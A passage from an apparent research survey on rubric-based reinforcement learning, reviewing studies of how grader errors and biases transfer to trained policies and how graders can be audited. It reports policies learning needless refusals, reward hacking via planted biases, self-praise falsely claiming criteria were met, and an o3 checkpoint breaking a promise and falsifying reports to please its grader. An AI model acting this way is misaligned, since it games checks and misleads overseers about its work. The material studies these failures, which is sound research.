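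This method adds no new criteria, so the rubric's original author keeps control of what the criteria say, but the gaps in the rubric remain. Averaged over many random selections, and before GRPO divides by the group's spread, dropping a share $f$ of the criteria only multiplies each response's advantage by $1-f$. A response that recommends grapefruit juice still loses nothing for it. On ResearchQA, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Sonnet rejected did fall, from 37.3% to 29.5%. But Sonnet was also applying a rubric, so the study measured resistance to undeserved credit and could not detect faults the rubric didn't list.

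Randomly selecting criteria can even create a gap in the rubric for a step. With a minimum of three criteria, the method would drop at most one of the blood-pressure rubric's four at a time. On a step that left out "alarms the reader needlessly", a terrifying response would not lose points either. *Rubric Dropout* mentions a possible extension that exempts criteria that must always count, but the rubric's author would have to specify them.

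## Experiments on what a trained model generalises from its grader

A grader's verdicts affect later users only if the policy applies what it learned to new prompts. Suppose a grader never gives credit for "ring the surgery". The policy might drop the phrase only in answers to the dizzy patient's question, or it might stop advising anyone to contact a surgery.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, looked for the dividing line in 814 training runs. They used short factual questions and no rubrics, so the setting is very different from medical advice. But because the questions had known answers, Yue and Vance could tell which of a grader's verdicts were wrong, and the verdicts were simple enough to edit by hand.

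### A reward for answering or abstaining

The policies were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each run trained one of them on 750 questions for 120 steps of GRPO and tested it on about 750 others. The policy could answer or output "I don't know". Its reward was 1 if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

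Some graders had the right answers, such as an answer key, or a good chance of knowing them, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Five others were open models of roughly the same size as the policies. They were given only the question and the answer, and returned a probability that the answer was right. With a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B grader accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies trained with it learned to answer every question. So Yue and Vance also ran stricter versions, raising each grader's threshold until it accepted half of the answers, 35% of them, or as many as the answer key did.

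A strict threshold makes some errors unavoidable. If a grader accepts a share $A$ of all answers and a share $\rho$ of the answers is right, the share of right answers it rejects is at least

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{A}{\rho}\right)$$

On PopQA, one of the three question sets, about 83% of Llama's answers were right. A grader that accepts only 35% of all the answers has to reject at least 58% of the right ones. The threshold fixes roughly how many right answers the grader rejects, and the grader's own tendencies determine which ones. This resembles discretion, but rejecting a right answer is still an error.

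### Verdicts on single answers

Lenient graders rewarded some wrong answers, and the policies memorised those answers for individual questions. A grader rewarded its own policy's wrong answers more often than other graders did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but 3 points on new ones. The result was clearer with an artificial grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, which left no pattern to learn. After training, it rewarded 83% to 85% of its policy's wrong answers on the training questions and 35% to 36% on new ones, about the rate expected by chance.

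Policies didn't generalise much from correct verdicts either. For a baseline, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and had it abstain where the fewest samples agreed, as often as the trained policy did. They scored both policies against the true answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the baseline. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with a grader that could see the reference answer scored 1.0 points above it, but neither lead was statistically distinguishable from zero.

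Training turned some wrong answers into right ones and about as many right ones into wrong ones. Training the policy only on its own majority answers had the same effect. Once this baseline change is subtracted, training with graders that had the correct answers added between 0.4 and 1.2 correct answers per hundred questions. According to Yue and Vance, this is because a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and no grader is available to select among them on a new question.

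### Verdicts on a kind of question

Among the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. At the strictest threshold, which required a 0.98 probability of being right, the Qwen3.5-9B grader rejected 11 of those 12 answers, though not for lack of knowledge. For example, it gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being right for the Roman Republic.

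To see what the policy had learned, Yue and Vance asked it for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had come up in training. Before training, Llama had correctly named 187 of the former capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 but 1% of the 65. It no longer named a capital for the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia or South Vietnam, but it still named Kazakhstan's.

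Strict grading alone explains part of this loss. The researchers also used an answer key that rejected some right answers at random, so that Llama abstained as often overall as it did under the graders. Llama then gave up 50% of the former capitals, compared with 89% to 98% under the four open graders tested this way. Qwen gave up 19% under random rejections and 53% to 82% under the graders. A similar loss appeared on questions of the form "In what country is X?". On new questions of this kind that Llama had been sure of and got right, the policies trained with the graders refused 83%, compared with 42% under random rejections and 3% under the answer key alone.

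To test the causal effect of the twelve verdicts on former capitals, Yue and Vance copied a grader's rejections onto the training questions as a fixed list, then edited only those twelve entries. The table shows how many of the unseen former capitals the policy refused. Dashes mark settings they did not run.

| Rejections copied from | Strictness | Policy | None of the twelve rejected | Four | Eight | All twelve |
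|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | accepts as many answers as the key | Llama | 5% | – | – | 90% |
| Mistral-Nemo | accepts 35% | Llama | 31% | 85% | 91% | 97% |
| Mistral-Nemo | accepts 35% | Qwen | 15% | 41% | 81% | 76% |

The top row is the most convincing, because the grader was lenient and the results of the two settings did not overlap. The three runs with all twelve answers accepted lost 0%, 1% and 13% of the category, and the three with all twelve rejected lost 79%, 93% and 100%. The strict rows have two runs per setting and are noisier; for example, one of the two Llama runs with none of the twelve rejected still lost 54%.

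### Beyond the grader's own verdicts

The policies distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their graders did, and came close to refusing former-state capitals as a rule. At its strictest, the OLMo-2 grader rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones. The Llama policies trained with that grader refused 89% of the former-state capitals and 5% of the present-day ones. Llama policies even refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that their own grader would have accepted, depending on the grader.

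The rounding can also lower a policy's refusal rate. When the OLMo-2 grader accepted as many answers as the key, it still rejected 44% of Llama's answers about former states, but its policies refused only 7%. So a developer could not predict the policy's behaviour in a category from the grader's rejection rate alone.

Training with the strict Qwen3.5-9B grader had made the Llama policies refuse questions they could still answer. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", these policies gave the right capital in 94% of the cases they had refused.

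The damage was not apparent from the usual statistics. Across the three question sets, at the same overall rate of abstention, policies trained by strict graders withheld 25.5 answers they had known per hundred new questions, and policies trained with random rejections withheld 26.6. The strict graders had shifted the refusals to particular kinds of question without adding to the total. In the lenient version of the twelve-verdict test, the policy lost nearly the whole category, but its average score fell only from 74.1 to 71.4.

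Using a panel of graders did not prevent these errors. A majority vote of all five open graders, set to the same strictness, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers. When trained with this vote, the Llama policy gave up 95% of the former capitals and the Qwen policy gave up 85%. The graders tended to reject the same right answers, even though they came from different developers.

The remedy that worked used no outside grader. The researchers rewarded a policy for giving the answer that at least 20 of 32 samples from the untrained model had given, and for abstaining when no answer reached 20. On average, these policies scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and they lost only about a tenth of the former capitals. The method is hard to adapt to a rubric, because a task like writing a letter to a dizzy patient has no single answer that 32 samples could share.

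### What would have to hold for rubrics

The result would carry over only if the grader's disputed verdicts followed something the policy can recognise. Yue and Vance compared kinds of grader decision by dividing each kind's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions, so 1 means full transfer and 0 means none.

| Grader's decision | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Rewarding an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
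| Rejecting right answers on a random half of each kind of question | 0.04 |
| Rewarding wrong answers that the other graders tend to reject | 0.09 |
| A strict grader's own rejections of right answers | 0.17–0.27 |
| Rewarding long answers | 0.67 |
| Rejecting most right answers to whole kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

If a grader withholds credit for "surgery" whenever a criterion says "prescriber", that habit could transfer to the trained model, whereas crediting the phrase inconsistently mostly adds noise. The effect also depends on how often right answers are rejected. Rejecting 80% of the right answers to a kind of question raised refusals on new questions of that kind by 39 percentage points, but rejecting 50% raised them by only 10. The effect on the trained model may therefore be small if graders divide fairly evenly over borderline responses.

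It is uncertain whether graders' verdicts on open-ended responses cluster in this way. Yue and Vance tried to extend their experiment by having two untrained policies answer 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories. Two graders' rejections of the harmless answers did not concentrate in any category, so the researchers trained no policy. The physicians' disputes over HealthBench criteria were also nearly impossible to predict from the text, though those were disagreements between people, not the habits of one grader. However, GPT-6.1-sol counted criteria very consistently, and a policy could learn from such a grader to collect many small credits.

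The policy also needs an alternative that fits any prompt. "I don't know" fits any factual question and always earned half the reward. A rubric-trained policy would need something as widely applicable, such as a stock warning or a habit of referring every patient to a doctor. GRPO can't reinforce the alternative if the policy never produces it during training. A rejected answer in this experiment lost its whole reward, whereas a response that fails a disputed criterion usually loses only part of it. If responses also differ on several other criteria, those differences may determine which responses training reinforces.

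The way a grader resolves conflicts between criteria seems more likely to transfer to the policy than the way it reads a single word. A grader that regularly puts completeness before brevity rewards a form of answer that a policy can reproduce on any prompt. When a grader rewarded long answers, its policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Liu and colleagues got very different response lengths when they used one set of rubrics with several graders, which fits this pattern.

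The inference would fail if borderline verdicts scattered, if other criteria penalised the shortcut, or if the loss disappeared in larger models. Yue and Vance saw weaker effects in three smaller policies, and their training included a penalty that kept each policy close to its starting point. They found no lost category at the default threshold. With live graders as lenient as the answer key, Llama lost an average of 42% of the former capitals under the Qwen3.5-9B grader, but single runs ranged from 10% to 68%.

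A direct test would use the twelve-verdict design. Researchers could take a set of medical prompts and make two copies of the grader's verdicts, one that credits every instance of "ring the surgery" and one that credits none. They would then train a policy on each copy and measure how often each policy sends patients to a surgery on new prompts.

### Biases planted in a rubric grader

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did use rubrics, and gave the grader a known leaning to see whether the policy would find it. In their testbed, CHERRL, one grader scores the response against the rubric and another checks for a single planted feature. The reward is

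$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. Added to the blood-pressure reward, a bonus of that size would be worth more than the 5/14 for naming the prescriber. Because the two parts stay separate, the researchers could watch the policy's real score and its use of the shortcut independently.

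They planted four preferences: particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each preference on each of two prompt sets, HealthBench and the instruction-following collection VerInstruct. Both graders were Qwen3.5-27B. The policy exploited the planted preference in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to add blessings on VerInstruct or to use the layout on HealthBench. The researchers think this is probably because it so rarely produced them there initially.

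They counted exploitation as starting at the step where both the gap between the biased and clean rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had passed a threshold. Because the choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The last column shows the policy's score on a related benchmark, which is IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench itself for HealthBench.

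| Training prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (step) | Detector's estimate | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | none | – | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | layout | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | none | – | – | – | 47.4 |
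| HealthBench | blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature accompanied good work early in training, over the first 60 steps. Let $p$ be the share of good responses (those with a clean score above 0.5) that have the feature, and $q$ the share of the other responses that have it. Then

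$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

If 20% of good responses and 10% of poor ones contained a blessing, the ratio would be 0.18/0.08, or 2.25. Within each set of prompts, exploitation began later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature found mainly in good responses gets reinforced along with them, while one found mainly in poor responses first has to overcome their lower rubric score. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but the order also held in the runs they repeated with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

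Once exploitation had begun, the feature spread quickly in every run except the one with the planted layout. When told to produce that layout, Qwen3-4B succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The layout took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus.

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most harm. It left the policy scoring well below the untrained model, which scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. The other two preferences exploited on HealthBench did less harm, cancelling much of the gain from training.

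These planted preferences concern things the rubric doesn't mention, so they show how a policy responds to a consistent preference, not how graders use discretion. A real grader's preference is probably weaker than a fixed bonus and mixed with several others. It may also affect how the grader applies a criterion, as when it more readily rates a response "helpful" because the response sounds confident.

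### How well the detector found them

The detector is a language-model agent that reads the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores in the training log. It is not given the clean score or any hint of what the researchers planted. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is, and narrows down the training step at which it took hold.

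The best version of the detector found all six cases and was 20 steps off on average. Most of that error came from the layout run, where it was 82 steps late but still within the range given by the twelve threshold pairs. General coding agents given the same logs also found all six but were less exact, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps, compared with the detector's 120. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six, and letting one of them see the scores did not help. Self-praise in a single response may look like ordinary confidence, and it stands out only when one compares hundreds of responses from different stages.

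Each of the six logs contained one shortcut that the policy had definitely exploited, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm, or how well it would handle several leanings at once. When the grader had discretion, someone also has to decide whether a growing habit was wanted. For example, a log can show that responses are getting longer, but it doesn't show whether they should be if the rubric asks for both completeness and brevity.

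### Shortcuts nobody planted

Self-praise also emerges when researchers don't deliberately induce it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained with supervised learning and then rubric-based reinforcement learning increasingly stated that its response met the rubric, even when the response lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt had asked for. In the blood-pressure case, such a response would include the sentence "the risk of stopping suddenly is explained above" when it isn't. By step 600, all eight responses earned full credit in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric score provided no training signal on those prompts. Crediting such a claim is plainly a grader error, but a policy can use the claim everywhere because it fits any prompt, as "I don't know" did.

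Growing disagreement between the training grader and other graders would be one sign that a policy is learning its grader's standards and not the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this for clinical consultations. A grader from the training grader's family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training, and on nearly half after training. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar increase in disagreement between a weak grader and their panel. *Rubric Dropout* defines reward hacking as learning to cater to the training grader's preferences.

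But the same clinical experiment suggests that the grader is not to blame for everything. Training raised the policy's score for covering the expected content by 5 points and lowered its score for appropriateness, on physicians' criteria held out from training, by 28 points. The same grader produced both scores, and a grader from the training grader's family also recorded a loss, though a smaller one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the damage to what the criteria checked rather than to the choice of grader. The trained policy also wrote four times as much as before, and longer answers may give graders more to disagree about.

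### Whether a policy takes on its grader's values

A grader's scores can pass on a preference to the model being trained (the policy), even when the scored responses have nothing to do with that preference. Earlier research showed that a model can pick up another model's traits by training on its number sequences or code, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether scores alone can also transfer a trait. The policy writes invented syllables or numbers, and a grader that researchers have trained to prefer one animal scores them. After training, the policy's preference has shifted towards that animal, compared with a policy whose grader preferred a different one.

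The paper traces this to a covariance. To a first approximation, one training step changes the policy's preference $m$ by

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A_i, s_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $A_i$ is the advantage of string $i$, and $s_i$ measures how much likelier the string becomes when the policy shifts slightly towards the animal. If the strings that score well are also the ones a more owl-loving policy would write, reinforcing them makes the policy more owl-loving.

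This effect depends on a close match between grader and policy. When the researchers gave graders the same preference using different data or a different underlying model, the graders favoured different strings, and the researchers detected no transfer. The risk is therefore greatest where a developer uses a grader closely related to the policy. Preferences about animals are also very different from a settled view on, say, patients' independence, which a grader could express much more directly through its verdicts on a loose criterion.

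There is less evidence about such values. Buyl and colleagues found no such transfer from their reward models, but they did not test what the trained models wrote.

### Predicting the grader

A policy that follows the criteria and one that predicts the grader produce the same outputs where the rubric's text determines the verdict, but different outputs where the grader errs or has discretion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes the two, though in coding tasks and without rubrics. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

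Their method changes the belief and watches the behaviour. They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's, the preferences are reversed. Setting the two against each other matters, because a model told only about the grader might adopt the style on the assumption that users like it too. If $R_1$ is how often the model uses the style when the documents say the grader prefers it, and $R_2$ is how often when they say the other party does, the measure is

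$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained: one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please the developer's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but it was unreliable for the model trained to please users.

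They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's pull on the model grew during training. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The grader's pull clearly increased on two of the four evaluations they examined most closely, and the results were mixed on the other two.

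One experiment tested the model's honesty by having it promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then giving it a task it could complete only with that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped the two goals.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward completion | When it is said to reward honesty | $\Delta$ |
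|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint on a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report. In some of its reasoning, the late checkpoint recalled both parties' preferences and decided to follow the grader's.

Models that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tests also responded more strongly. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The large difference between the starting figures shows that the tendency depends on the model as well as on this kind of training.

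Applying this to rubrics takes some caution, because the documents stated what the grader would reward, whereas a policy in rubric training normally has to infer this from its rewards. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a policy can also pick up a grader's habits without representing a grader at all. The policies that gave up former capitals or praised their own answers may only have learned that certain responses earn reward. The same document training could separate the two explanations. One copy of a rubric-trained policy would learn from documents that graders accept "ring the surgery" while doctors want the prescriber named, and the other would learn the reverse.

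## Attempts to audit and narrow grader discretion

An audit of a grader's discretion has to establish which verdicts the rubric left open, what decided them, and how they affected the policy. Researchers have made the most progress on identifying the open verdicts, because disagreement is easy to count. It is harder to learn why a grader judged a borderline response as it did, because the grader's own explanation is weak evidence.

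### Finding the verdicts that a rubric leaves open

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure a rule's ambiguity by how much people disagree about its consequences rather than how vague it sounds. Their measure, DELTA, needs several rules on one subject, a set of cases and a group of raters. They built it for laws and policies, but rubric criteria can also serve as the rules and responses as the cases.

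Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? For a criterion, the questions would be whether the text awards the credit and whether it withholds it. A rater scores 1 for "awards", 0 for "withholds", and ½ for giving the same answer to both questions, which suggests that the rater can't tell. With $x_k$ for the score of rater $k$, $\bar{x}$ for the average over $\ell$ raters and $s^2$ for the variance, the disagreement on one case is

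$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k} x_k(1-x_k) \;+\; 4s^2$$

The sum measures how uncertain individual raters are, and $4s^2$ measures how much they differ from one another. A rule's DELTA score is the average of $d$ over all cases.

Suppose ten clinicians judge whether "ring the surgery" earns credit, and six say yes, two say no and two can't say. The average is 0.7 and $d$ is 0.84, of which 0.20 comes from uncertainty and 0.64 from disagreement. But if the nine other responses in the set cause no dispute, the criterion's DELTA score is only 0.084. An auditor should therefore look at individual cases as well as the average. Dong and colleagues also stress that scores are comparable only between rules tested on the same cases by the same raters.

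The method depends on finding cases that expose the disagreement. Dong and colleagues give GPT-5 two versions of a rule and ask for cases that comply with one and violate the other. Given "advises contacting the prescriber" and "advises contacting a clinician", it might produce "ask the nurse at your surgery". GPT-5 also creates the simulated raters in opposing pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answers as each of them.

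To check the simulated raters against people, the researchers wrote 20 university speech policies and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, split evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was moderate, at 0.48, and the test covered only one topic. It also provides little evidence about generated cases, since it used real ones.

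A model's direct ratings of each policy's ambiguity, on a scale from 1 to 7, matched the human scores less well, even when the prompt told the model to imagine how people might disagree. A rubric author who wants to know whether a criterion is clear would probably learn more by having a model work through cases than by asking it for a rating. Dong and colleagues have not yet shown that DELTA predicts disputes in practice. They cite a more specialised method by Hall and Paschal, who scored prediction-market contracts on a clarity checklist and found that the scores helped to predict which contracts people later disputed.

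Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use disagreement to decide which criteria to keep. Several graders apply a criterion to $n$ responses and agree unanimously on $a$ of them. The criterion's estimated measurability is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1+a}{2+n}$$

The added numbers stop a criterion from looking perfect after only a few tests. With ten responses, a criterion with unanimity on nine scores 0.83, and one with unanimity on eight scores 0.75. Only the first is kept at a threshold of 0.80, the strictest that Chen and colleagues tried.

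An earlier method kept a criterion only if the graders agreed on every response. This is far too strict because graders make mistakes. If three graders each independently get 4.5% of verdicts wrong, they will agree on all ten responses only about a quarter of the time, even when the criterion is perfectly clear.

Chen and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 items, and each passes 90 of the 100. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. On JudgmentBench, a set of human-labeled legal tasks, filtering raised kappa between the graders' majority verdict and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743.

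The higher figure covers only the criteria that passed the threshold, and those may be easier for people to apply too. On a finance benchmark, the same threshold kept 286 of 624 criteria for one kind of task and 81 of 195 for another. The correlation between a criterion's measurability and agreement with the reference labels was 0.56 and 0.59 on that benchmark, where models had supplied the labels, but only 0.13 on the legal tasks, where people had. The graders also answered "met" 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for people, and filtering doesn't fully correct this difference.

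The filter needs at least three graders to be informative. Removing a disputed criterion can also do more harm than keeping it. If the filter removed "advises contacting the prescriber", the blood-pressure rubric would lose its most heavily weighted criterion, and a response that never mentions a clinician could score 9/9.

Neither method separates discretion from grader error. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that even frontier models' verdicts on fine-grained criteria contain substantial noise, so a person has to read the disputed cases to tell whether they reflect discretion or error.

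### Whether explanations reveal what decided a verdict

Many graders write a short justification with each verdict, which may show what decided the case. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether such justifications mention an influence they had planted. Six models chose the better of two answers and gave a reason. The researchers labeled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, both made-up dates, and then swapped the labels. The texts stayed the same, so the labels should have made no difference.

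The table shows how far five of the models' choices moved towards the answer labelled 2025, and how often their reasons mentioned the date.

| Grader | Factual answers: shift | Reason mentions date | Creative writing: shift | Reason mentions date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 57% | 29% | 5% |
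| Llama 3 70B | 37% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

The sixth model, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71% on creative writing and never mentioned the date. Labels that attributed an answer to an expert, another person or a language model also influenced verdicts, but the labels almost never appeared in the reasons.

These are older models, and rubric graders don't normally see labels like these. A stated reason, such as an answer's clarity, may also be partly true. But an auditor who read only the reasons would have missed the factor that the experiment showed was changing the verdicts. The reasons omitted it most completely on creative writing, where the choice depends more on judgment, as it does with a loose criterion.

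In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) examined how labels affect a grader's explanation when its verdict doesn't change. Five graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters each compared summaries with essentially the same content, one labeled as written by a language model and the other by an older program. When a misleading label left the verdict unchanged, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's still used language that matched the label. For the other three graders, the share was at most 10%.

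The paper also reports that explanations with the same verdict differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those values correspond to cosine similarities of −0.50 to −0.62 under the paper's formula. Such low similarities would be surprising for two explanations of the same comparison, so the reported differences are hard to trust.

Tapwal and colleagues' remedy makes the grader write notes on each criterion with quoted passages, then locks the notes and has the grader score from them alone. When the researchers first showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, graders changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with an ordinary prompt and 5% to 22% with locked notes. Graders with locked notes also declared far more ties, which was the right answer for summaries this similar. The researchers give no confidence intervals. For a rubric, locked notes would at least show that the grader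 relied on "ring the surgery", but the grader would still have to decide whether those words earn the credit.

Having another model check a grader's explanations may not help much. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models rated explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings were barely better than guessing at picking out the faithful ones. They did better when asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 on that question, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. The explanations were not about grading, but the result suggests asking a grader for a prediction that an auditor can test. If the grader says it withheld credit because the response didn't name the prescriber,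 the auditor can add the name and have the response graded again.

A grader's explanation can still expose an error if it contradicts the verdict. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does *not* ask the user for more information. Han and Kim found that Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that a response had asked for more information and so failed, but then marked the criterion as met.

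Testing how verdicts respond to edited answers gives firmer evidence. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a valid grader to keep its verdict when an edit preserves the quality being judged, and to change it when a small edit alters that quality. For example, an answer should keep its credit if "call the doctor who prescribed it" becomes "phone the doctor who prescribed it", but lose it if "doctor who prescribed it" becomes "friend who takes it". High agreement with existing labels doesn't replace such tests, because a program that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

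Other experiments change the grading instructions and keep the response the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels but kept the definitions, so that the best level might become 1 instead of 5. To account for ordinary inconsistency, it compared the effect with the difference between two runs of the same grader on the original numbering. The reversal affected every grader to some extent. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a grader's verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the prompt. For example, a grader might accept "ring the surgery" when it sees the prescriber criterion alone but reject it when "is brief" appears beside it, which would mean that something other than the criterion's text is affecting the verdict.

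### Interpretive canons and rewritten rules

Lawyers narrow judges' discretion by agreeing on how to read a text or by rewriting it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on model graders, using 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. The graders judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with the rules.

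They measure consistency by entropy. Let $P(y)$ be the share of interpreters who reach verdict $y$ on rule $c$ in conversation $s$. The disagreement is

$$D_c(s) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

The value is 0 when the graders are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. Among five graders, a four-to-one vote gives 0.72 and a three-to-two vote gives 0.97. The researchers average this value over 5,000 conversations.

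On 20 of the 56 rules, five open-weight models given no guidance disagreed in more than half the conversations. The researchers then told all five to follow the same interpretive strategy, chosen from twelve based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement, measured by entropy, was highest or nearly highest when the models had no strategy. Almost any strategy reduced disagreement on a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

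Someone still has to choose the strategy, and the choice can determine the verdict. "Ring the surgery" would probably fail under a narrow reading and pass under a broad one. Without a named strategy, the five models tended towards broad readings, though not on every rule. Naming one at least lets the developer make the choice openly and apply it to every response.

For rule rewriting, one model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each conversation under all twelve strategies. A smaller model proposed ten revisions of a rule per round, and the version with the lowest entropy went into the next round. The researchers also trained the rewriter with GRPO, rewarding it for consistent verdicts and small edits. The table gives shortened versions of the rules and their average entropy on conversations not used for the rewriting.

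| Original rule: a response must… | Revised rule: a response must… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain anything that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
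| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

With twelve interpreters, a single dissent gives an entropy of 0.41, so an average of 0.027 means that at most about 7% of conversations produced any disagreement. But the first three revisions replace a requirement to do something with a ban on doing the opposite. A soup recipe plainly doesn't condone cruelty, but it's unclear whether it "opposes cruelty". Some of the new agreement may therefore come from rules that ordinary responses can hardly break. A rule that every response passes, or every response fails, would score perfectly on this measure. The equivalent for the blood-pressure rubric would be "does not discourage contacting the prescriber", which graders could apply consistently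 but would no longer reward responses for advising that contact.

He and colleagues had seven people compare the old and new rules, and selected revisions in which most of the seven saw no substantial change of meaning. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee agreement with what the rule's author intended. The twelve interpreters were also one model given twelve instructions, so they may differ less than twelve people would.

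### Rewriting the clauses that graders dispute

Han and Kim tested whether removing disagreement among graders brings their judgments closer to people's. They had a model split each rubric into clauses, had five graders apply every clause to a sample of items, and ranked the clauses by how often pairs of graders disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most disputed clauses after being shown the items the graders had disagreed on and the graders' reasons, but no human labels.

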